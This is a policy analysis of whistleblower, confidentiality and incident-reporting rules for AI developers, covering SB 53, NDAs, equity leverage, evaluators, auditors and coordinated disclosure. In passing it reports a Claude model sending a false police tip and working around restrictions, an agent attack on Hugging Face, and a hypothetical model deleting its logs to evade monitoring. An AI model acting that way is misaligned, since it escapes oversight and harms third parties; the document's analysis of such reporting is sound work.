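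The date of discovery is also unclear. If OpenAI discovered the incident on or after 6 July, its announcement on 21 July came within 15 days, although a public announcement is not the same as a report to the state. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. If that counted as discovery, the 15 days would have run out by mid-June. The outside investigators could not determine the date, because they covered only 26 June to 13 July and had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew and when. The employees who had emailed executives about poor monitoring might have known more.

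### Proposals to widen the duty

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The headline's claim that OpenAI once fought the law is a little unfair. OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI complained about fragmented regulation but did not name SB 53, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

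OpenAI's definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and would not require injury or proof of deception. As reported, though, the proposal describes a duty to monitor, so the law would still have to require developers to report what they find.

Newsom ordered a review on 18 September, partly to make loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" count as critical safety incidents, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The same week, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

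None of these recommendations is law yet. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin writes that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

Arnold and Llerena would have developers report anything that was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology, or exposed a safety or security failure. This risks giving the state more reports than it can use. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Very short deadlines can also take staff away from stopping the incident, so Arnold and Llerena would ask for a brief notice when speed matters and a full account later. That seems sensible, particularly as California's present report is little more than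 a brief notice.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A shorter deadline would have done little about another incident that July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

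The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did no harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press coverage including Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They had good reason to object, since a believable false tip could send detectives after an innocent person.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model misled the police, not its developer. The act also only encourages reports about models below its computing threshold, and this model may well have been below it. OpenAI's proposed wording would probably not have covered the incident either, because sending a tip through a public website bypasses no security controls and takes no confidential information.

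All of these deadlines start when a company learns something. Even a 48-hour limit would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after Anthropic noticed the tip. SB 53 does not say that a company has "discovered" what it would have found with reasonable diligence, so a developer that monitors its models badly may get more time than one that monitors them well. OpenAI's proposal is useful here because a duty to monitor would make a short reporting deadline harder to avoid.

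### Working out whether a report is late

Suppose all three state laws are in force and apply to a large developer. On Monday 1 March 2027, an automatic alert shows that a model doing ordinary internal work has deleted records of its own actions. On 4 March an engineer confirms that the model did this to avoid the company's monitoring. On 12 March a review panel concludes that the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. On 20 March a colleague learns that nobody has told any state.

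The colleague first needs a discovery date, and there are three candidates.

| Possible discovery date | California deadline (15 days) | New York and Illinois deadline (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, the alert | 16 March | 4 March |
| 4 March, the engineer's confirmation | 19 March | 7 March |
| 12 March, the panel's conclusion | 27 March | 15 March |

In California, it seems most natural to count the deadline from the engineer's confirmation. An alert may have an innocent cause, and a company that could wait for a panel to approve every element of the definition could postpone its deadline for as long as it liked. No court appears to have decided the point. On 20 March the California report is late if counted from two of the three dates, and on 28 March it would be late counted from any of them. A colleague who can wait until then has a simpler case to make. If the danger is continuing,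 waiting may be wrong, and a covered employee can report the danger itself without proving that any deadline has passed.

The colleague also has to match the event to one of the four kinds of incident, with evidence for each part of the definition. Here, the colleague needs evidence of the deception, of the increased risk, and that no evaluation designed to elicit deception was under way. The third point is easy to get wrong. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, although Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". Whether the model is above the computing threshold also matters, and the colleague may have to ask someone else about that.

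The last step is to find out whether the company failed to report. The lack of a public announcement is no evidence of this, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The colleague can ask the people responsible for regulatory filings whether and when they sent a report. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a filing the engineers never heard about, but asking also identifies the colleague.

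Outsiders have less evidence. Victims sometimes publish their own accounts, as Hugging Face did, and these can show that an incident had happened by a certain date. The state may pass reports on to the governor, legislators or the federal government, so a legislator might be able to find out what an ordinary citizen cannot. According to CalMatters (2025), even these officials may receive versions that leave out details the company calls trade secrets.

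From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The office has to review every report from a developer, so if a summary showed no cases of deceptive models, no developer had reported one in the period it covered. Someone who knew of a case could then tell that the developer had not reported it in that period, provided the summary separated incidents by type. In Illinois, outsiders should eventually have more information, because developers will have to publish redacted versions of their yearly audits, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

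Someone who cannot find out whether the company reported an incident can report it themselves. California's system accepts reports from any member of the public, and New York and Illinois will have similar ones. The report only has to describe the incident, not accuse the company of hiding it. But California's office has no duty to read reports from the public. An employee who wants legal protection also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so their report should include the dates that suggest the company's own report is late.

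## Confidentiality agreements, equity and company documents

Someone with good evidence and a legal right to report it may still have signed an agreement to stay silent, and may own shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. The files containing the evidence also belong to the company.

### Three kinds of clause

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person from revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based only on public facts, so a former employee who calls a company's release schedule reckless could break one without revealing a secret. An arbitration clause sends disputes, including claims of retaliation, to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It doesn't forbid disclosure, but it usually keeps the evidence out of public view.

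Whistleblower laws override these clauses only for the disclosures they protect.

| Law | Promises of silence that it overrides | Can the company still insist on arbitration? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Those that block a covered employee's protected report | Probably |
| California's Silenced No More Act | Non-disparagement terms in exit agreements, if they cover unlawful acts in the workplace | Probably |
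| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Those that hinder anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation | Probably, for a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Those that give up the right to make a protected report | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Those that block a protected report | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Those that block a protected report or public disclosure | No |
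| British law | Those that block a protected disclosure | No |

SB 53 bans only agreements that stop employees from reporting to the officials and colleagues listed in the act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates the ban by describing it as covering agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. The Silenced No More Act doesn't limit who may hear about an unlawful act, so it might free a former employee to tell a newspaper about a breach of SB 53. But it mainly targets harassment and discrimination, and a court might not count a skipped safety test as an unlawful act in the workplace. None of the American laws in the table clearly overrides a promise not to tell a journalist about a danger that breaks no law.

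### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its technology advanced. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to reporting by Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Futurism. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or broke it after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

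Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, while Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts it at about $1.7 million.

Vox published the story in May 2024. A day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Within days, as Gizmodo reported, Vox obtained documents containing such terms and signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures make his ignorance harder to excuse, though he may not have read every clause.

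OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from non-disparagement agreements unless the obligation was mutual. Early reports that Kokotajlo had lost his equity therefore seem to have been premature. When he refused to sign, he did not know that the company would back down. It did so because of press coverage, since no court or regulator had intervened.

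Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some exit agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

That month, Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) described a complaint to the SEC. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and required staff to give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

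On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, a list of any SEC investigations, and the number of times employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. There appears to be no public record of what the SEC did with the complaint. The SEC often closes investigations without announcing them, so the lack of a record does not show that it found the agreements lawful.

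### Rule 21F-17

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording can breach the rule even if nobody is kept from reporting to the SEC because of it.

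The SEC first enforced the rule over the wording of a contract in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC fined KBR although it knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting. The rule also covers private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, for exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards.

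Most whistleblower laws make a confidentiality clause unenforceable against protected disclosures but don't forbid companies from writing one. The employee has to speak first and then, if the company sues, persuade a judge that the law protected the disclosure. A company loses little by writing an unenforceable clause, because the worst likely outcome is that a court ignores it, and until then it may silence everyone who believes it. Sayidali and colleagues find this weakness in the current federal AI bills and want Congress to copy the SEC's approach, which forbids the clause itself. This is the more useful model, since it helps people who have not yet decided to speak. SB 53 also forbids such clauses, but only where they would block a covered employee's protected report.

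Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC, and only about securities law. Enforcement is also rare. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC brought a record 11 cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers, and it had brought 32 in total by November 2024. The largest penalty, $18 million, was against J.P. Morgan Securities, whose agreements had restricted clients, not staff.

### Why unenforceable agreements still work

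Those enforcement figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) draws on interviews with four federal agencies and with six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that broad or unclear NDAs discourage people from reporting. They explained that a court would probably not enforce a very broad agreement, but an employee may not know this, and finding out means paying a lawyer.

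Some agreements also require a person to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, told GAO that some people had therefore refused to cooperate or limited what they said. Others answered only after alerting the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers and shape testimony.

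The FTC began investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). The agency has no power to protect informants from retaliation, but an employee in California who gave it information about a breach of law could still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

GAO's report provides good evidence of how NDAs discourage people from speaking up. But GAO chose the organisations by judgement and did not survey employees, so nobody can calculate from the report how many warnings NDAs prevented.

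### Equity as leverage

Unlike an ordinary NDA, the exit agreements put at risk money that employees thought they already owned. At a private company, even employees whose shares are safe usually can't sell them freely and must wait for a tender offer, a sale the company arranges with chosen investors.

OpenAI had held three employee share sales by June 2024, and former employees typically sold months after current ones, according to a CNBC article that Newsio republished. In December 2024, OpenAI let about 400 current and former employees sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, Goldman (2024) reported. The company still decided who could sell, when, and on what terms.

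Back pay does not make up for this kind of loss. Suppose a company unlawfully fires an engineer who earns $400,000 a year and holds shares worth $3 million. The company then makes a tender offer that only current staff can accept. After two years the engineer wins double back pay of $1.6 million, which is $800,000 more than the lost wages. But if the shares have fallen by 60 percent, the engineer has lost $1.8 million by not being able to sell, and is $1 million worse off overall.

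A court could award compensation for the missed sale, but Sayidali and colleagues warn that it might treat the value of a private company's shares as too speculative. It is also unclear whether the federal bills would count taking back equity as retaliation, so Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that says it is. That would settle the clearest case, but Congress would also need to mention exclusion from share sales, which a company can threaten without taking back any shares.

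The leverage weakens as employees turn shares into cash. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026, according to the headline of Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). The leverage also weakens when a company goes public, because the market sets a price that a court can use. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, while OpenAI has postponed its listing until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

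Even at Anthropic, most employees can't sell all their shares at once. They could sell 10 percent on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that they must use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, often with a 60-day wait. These restrictions are meant to prevent insider trading. But an employee who knows of a hidden danger that would lower the share price generally can't lawfully set up a new plan until the danger is public, and by then the shares may be worth less.

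### What a discloser may take and hand over

A company can sue someone who reveals its trade secrets, and prosecutors can sometimes bring charges. A 2016 federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives immunity from both under trade-secret law to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also applies to disclosing the secret in a court filing made under seal. It covers contractors and consultants, whom SB 53 leaves out.

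The company must mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements. If it does not, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees when it sues the employee or contractor over trade secrets.

Because the immunity applies to reports of a "violation of law", a covered employee who reports a lawful danger to California's Attorney General may not have it if the report contains trade secrets, even though SB 53 protects the employee against retaliation. The immunity also does not clearly extend to reports to the European AI Office, which is not a federal, state or local authority. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or private safety organisations.

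The immunity covers disclosing a secret, but does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get it. The immunity is also a defence that the employee may have to prove. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the case at the start because it could not yet tell what he had taken or whether he had another use for the documents.

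Courts are especially hard on people who copy far more than they need. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a subsidiary of the defence company General Dynamics, copied about eleven gigabytes of files while preparing a fraud claim. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a judgment that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether the law might protect someone who took only documents reasonably necessary to the claim, but said such a person would have to justify each choice. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), another appeals court considered how the employee had obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained, and whether she could have preserved the evidence in another way.

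A discloser who can give a regulator a document's title and date may not need to copy it, because the regulator can demand it from the company. But the company might delete the document first, so the discloser has reason to speak to a lawyer early and to keep dated notes that contain no secrets.

Some material, most clearly model weights, needs separate handling even when the recipient is an official. A copy of the weights outside the company's security could let someone run the model without safeguards, and a test record would usually be better evidence about a deployment decision.

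Someone disclosing an exploitable flaw can usually describe what an attacker could do without giving the working method. The full details should go only to people who can fix the flaw or check it securely.

Hazardous test content needs the same care. The evaluator whose model gave correct instructions for producing a dangerous virus could report the date of the test, the score and the expert who graded it, but leave the instructions on the company's system. Emailing them to a general government inbox might spread the information that made the model dangerous.

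### The company's case for secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to restrict what staff take out of the company. Competitors and foreign governments would like to obtain their methods, and an outsider who knows how a company's network is built can attack it more easily. Insiders can also be a threat. Federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

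Confidentiality can also help safety work inside the company. If executives expect every document to leak, they may share safety results with fewer people, possibly excluding the staff most likely to notice a mistake.

Secrecy about a method or a network also protects a company from criticism it deserves. Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies' property rights in their software are a central obstacle to holding them accountable, and that whistleblower protection could help overcome it. Such secrecy is still much easier to defend than a ban on criticism, which protects no secret.

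A company's claim that someone mishandled information can be hard to judge. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. In an open letter, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

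OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be sensitive even in a document meant to improve safety.

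Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not settle whether the firings were right. That depends on what the three shared, whether OpenAI had authorised them to share that kind of material with that recipient, and how it had treated other staff who did the same. Publishing this evidence could reveal the information OpenAI says it was protecting, but an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence.

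## Auditors, evaluators and security researchers

Korbak's job at OpenAI included talking to METR, an evaluator that sees confidential material only because developers choose to share it. An auditor may be able to demand such material, because a law or contract requires the audit. A security researcher who tests a public model uninvited has no special access.

| | Auditor with a mandate | Invited evaluator | Uninvited researcher |
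|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Internal records, and sometimes the unredacted versions of published documents | The models and documents that the developer shares, often before release | What any customer sees, plus anything a flaw exposes |
| What they signed | An audit contract with security and confidentiality rules | An access agreement, usually with an NDA | The ordinary terms of service, or the rules of a reward programme |
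| Who controls publication | Mostly the developer, within limits set by the law or contract | The evaluator, subject to the developer's redactions and sometimes its approval | The researcher |
| What they can lose | The client | Access, and good relations with the developer | Their account and any reward, and they may face a lawsuit |

Companies use the titles loosely, so the agreement a person signed is a better guide than what the company calls them.

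### What evaluators agree to

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, with no formal commitment to give METR access. By 2025 METR was publishing reports on particular models and disclosing some of the terms it worked under. In April it warned that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. In August it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of its report on GPT-5.

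Needing the company's approval to publish is a more serious limit than having little time to test. Readers can put less trust in a test they know was hurried, but they can't tell whether a company's lawyers removed anything, or what they removed.

The companies in METR's 2026 pilot had no such veto, but they did influence the public report. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could use. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a notice, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it omitted some supporting details without a note. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the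 companies on safety or capabilities.

METR did not name the company with the weakest monitoring. Doing so would have helped customers and regulators judge that company's deployments, but it might also have driven the company out of the pilot. METR probably learned more by being tactful, though it shared less of what it knew with the public.

An evaluator who is worried about a result may have few people to ask. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets, but if the result reaches a newspaper, only a few people could have been the source. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies record which files a reviewer opens, which is sensible security but would also make a source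 easier to identify.

Access to models creates a bigger conflict of interest for METR than money does. METR runs on donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But it accepts model access and usage credits from developers, which it uses for its own research as well as its evaluations. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers even if they pay it nothing.

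### The gap in protection

Suppose a METR researcher finds that a developer left a bad test result out of its system card, and reports this to California's Attorney General. The developer then ends her access, and METR, which needs the developer's cooperation, moves her to other work.

SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against its own covered employees, so it does not protect an outside evaluator who works for METR. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code may stop METR from punishing her for reporting a breach of law, but it gives her no claim against the developer. Federal trade-secret immunity should protect her if the developer sues over secrets that she gave the Attorney General in confidence, but it would not restore her access if the developer revoked it.

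Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often work through a partnership instead of a paid contract. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers a developer's independent contractors, but it may not cover these evaluators or the staff of contracted firms. Yet both groups are well placed to notice that a developer has reported its results selectively, designed a test that would predictably understate a model's abilities, or misled a regulator.

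Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. Developers almost always want such an agreement because it contains a promise of secrecy, and an evaluator could use that same agreement to prove that the law protects her.

Two precedents extend whistleblower protection beyond an organization's own employees to those of its contractors. *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) concerned mutual funds that were public companies but had no employees, because private firms ran them. Two people who worked for those firms said they had suffered retaliation after raising concerns about the funds. The Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of a public company's contractors. Otherwise, hardly anyone who could see fraud at such a fund would have had protection. A federal statute,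 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report wrongdoing.

Both precedents are good support for protecting people who are not on the payroll of the organisation they report on, but weaker support for a claim against that organisation. In *Lawson*, the firms accused of retaliation were the workers' own employers, and section 4712 likewise mainly restrains the contractor that employs the person. An evaluator also needs protection from a developer that has never employed her. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence a person's work for the developer under a written contract, and to let that person sue directly in federal court.

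Even then, it is unclear what she could win. Double back pay would give her nothing if she lost access to the developer's systems but kept her salary, and a judge might be reluctant to order the developer to restore that access. Gitau and colleagues also propose a fine of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would probably deter a large developer more than her damages would.

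The breadth of the definition seems tolerable, though a developer might object that it covers business customers who sign agreements to try a model before release. These customers would still need to reasonably believe that the information showed a danger or a breach, and to take it to one of the recipients listed in the bill.

Evaluators face another difficulty because finding bad results is their job. Ganz and Koch explain that the law in some states does not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning disclosures made as part of a person's normal work. An employer could argue that an evaluator who reported a dangerous result was merely doing her job. Ganz and Koch want statutes to protect duty speech expressly and to cover both assessment organisations and their employees.

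Government testers have somewhat better protection. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June added a voluntary scheme under which developers can give agencies access for up to 30 days before a wider release (Mondaq, 2026). The law protects federal employees who work on these tests if they report a substantial and specific danger. But the order relies on classified benchmarks, and employees generally can't lawfully disclose classified results to the public. Outsiders also can't check what the reviewers agreed to. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that the administration would share the details only with selected companies.

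### When a financial auditor must tell the government

An evaluator who finds something alarming may usually decide whether to take it further. The auditor of a public company's accounts sometimes has no choice. Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and its text appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*. It works like this:

1. An auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act must determine whether one has probably occurred and how it might affect the company's accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management as soon as practicable and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.
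2. The auditor must then report directly to the whole board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate action, and their failure would probably justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
3. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the SEC, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
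4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead, but it must still send the report by the same deadline.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it does not, the auditor must do so by Wednesday.

The duty to report even after resigning is especially valuable. An auditor who could simply leave would have an easy way to avoid a quarrel with a client, and the public might never learn why it had left. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit over what the auditor wrote in its report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an auditor that deliberately fails to send one. (A separate rule sometimes lets an individual auditor seek a whistleblower award 120 days after raising a matter internally.)

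Section 10A sets no fixed period for the early stages of investigating, telling the committee and giving managers a chance to act, so months may pass before the one-day deadlines apply. It also covers only illegal acts, and whether an auditor must go beyond the committee depends on how the act affects the accounts. Meta and Alphabet already have auditors with these duties, but a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would hardly change either company's accounts. An auditor who learned of a breach of SB 53 might have to tell the audit committee but could then stop there. Auditors are also unlikely to read a model's test results while checking revenue.

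### Illinois's audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits of their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of published documents. That is much more access than METR can insist on. The developer may, however, restrict note-taking, impose confidentiality requirements and make the auditor read documents on its premises.

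The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must explain its redactions much as California requires.

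The act does not require the auditor to tell the state anything. Suppose an auditor discovers on 1 February 2029 that a system card falsely denied a dangerous test result, and delivers its report on 1 June. The developer has until 1 July to send the state a copy, so officials might learn of the false statement five months after the auditor did, with the model on sale throughout. The delay could be longer, because the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

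The audit may also miss an unreported incident, because the auditor checks compliance with one section of the act and the duty to report critical safety incidents is in another. The audit would cover such an incident only if it also involved a breach of the checked section, for example if the developer had not followed the incident procedure in its own framework.

An auditor can still trigger a reporting deadline indirectly. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If the auditor gives managers those facts in writing, the developer will find it hard to claim that it did not know. The auditor could also use the state's system for reports from the public, but the act does not clearly exempt such reports from the confidentiality requirements. Its whistleblower section protects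 a developer's covered employees and does not mention auditors.

The Illinois act's rules on auditor independence are looser than those for financial auditors. Under the act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act also forbids financial auditors to sell bookkeeping, management and various other services to companies they audit, and requires the lead audit partner to be replaced after five years. It bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on the company's audit as the firm's employee during the previous year. The independent audit committee of the company's board hires and oversees the auditor.

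AI audits could adopt most of these rules, and letting independent directors choose the auditor seems the most useful. A ban on recent moves between auditor and client would be harder to apply, because few people can judge the safety of leading models and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. It is also unclear whether free model access of the kind METR accepts counts as a financial interest under the Illinois act.

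### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses. Each company promised to have its own safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside "auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

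In December the companies agreed to hire the outside auditors by the 31st. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start before there is a standard to audit against. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

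Under the published clauses, the auditor reports to the board committee, and neither has to tell the government or the public if managers ignore a problem. The clauses include the early steps of section 10A but not the last two. The committee could still be useful, because directors who receive a written warning cannot easily claim later that they didn't know.

The six companies could add the missing steps to their audit contracts without waiting for a law. A contract could require the board to notify California's Attorney General within a few days of receiving a report of a serious uncorrected breach, and allow the auditor to do so if the board did not. Staff might be less open with an auditor who could report to the state, but few should worry if this applied only to serious breaches that managers had already refused to fix.

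Legislators may eventually impose something similar. The draft Great American AI Act would have required large developers to get audits from designated Independent Verification Organizations, according to Mondaq. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Neither proposal by itself determines whom an auditor must tell.

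### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually follow the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company about a flaw before publishing it. The company then has time to protect its users before attackers learn the details, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to act quickly.

Researchers customarily give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, largely because Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted that period. If the company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle such reports, normally allows 45 days. None of these periods is a legal deadline.

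Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and AI researchers have done the same. In 2023 a group from Google DeepMind and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

Security researchers customarily give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but this custom fits AI models less well than ordinary software. A developer may not be able to remove a dangerous ability without retraining the model, although it can often block the worst requests quickly. The same weakness may affect several companies' models, and telling only one of them leaves the others exposed. If anyone can download the model, no update will reach the copies people already have. Ninety days is also a long time when a developer releases a new model every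 few months, so a researcher may need to check whether the successor still has the flaw before publishing.

### How OpenAI received two reports

Two reports to OpenAI in 2026 show how much a researcher's experience can depend on who reads the message. Both were about ordinary security flaws, which are easier to prove than a bad deployment decision.

In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with help from an Anthropic model. The flaw could have exposed employees' internal messages. OpenAI first objected to Hacktron's methods. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to the New York Times report that DT Next republished. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

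Stuckey's irritation is partly understandable. A company may reasonably want researchers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and the report does not give enough detail to judge whether Hacktron went further than necessary. But a researcher who had received that first message and no apology might well have taken the next flaw straight to a journalist.

In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could have exposed a ChatGPT user's private conversations. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report stalled in OpenAI's official reward programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. It paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious problem.

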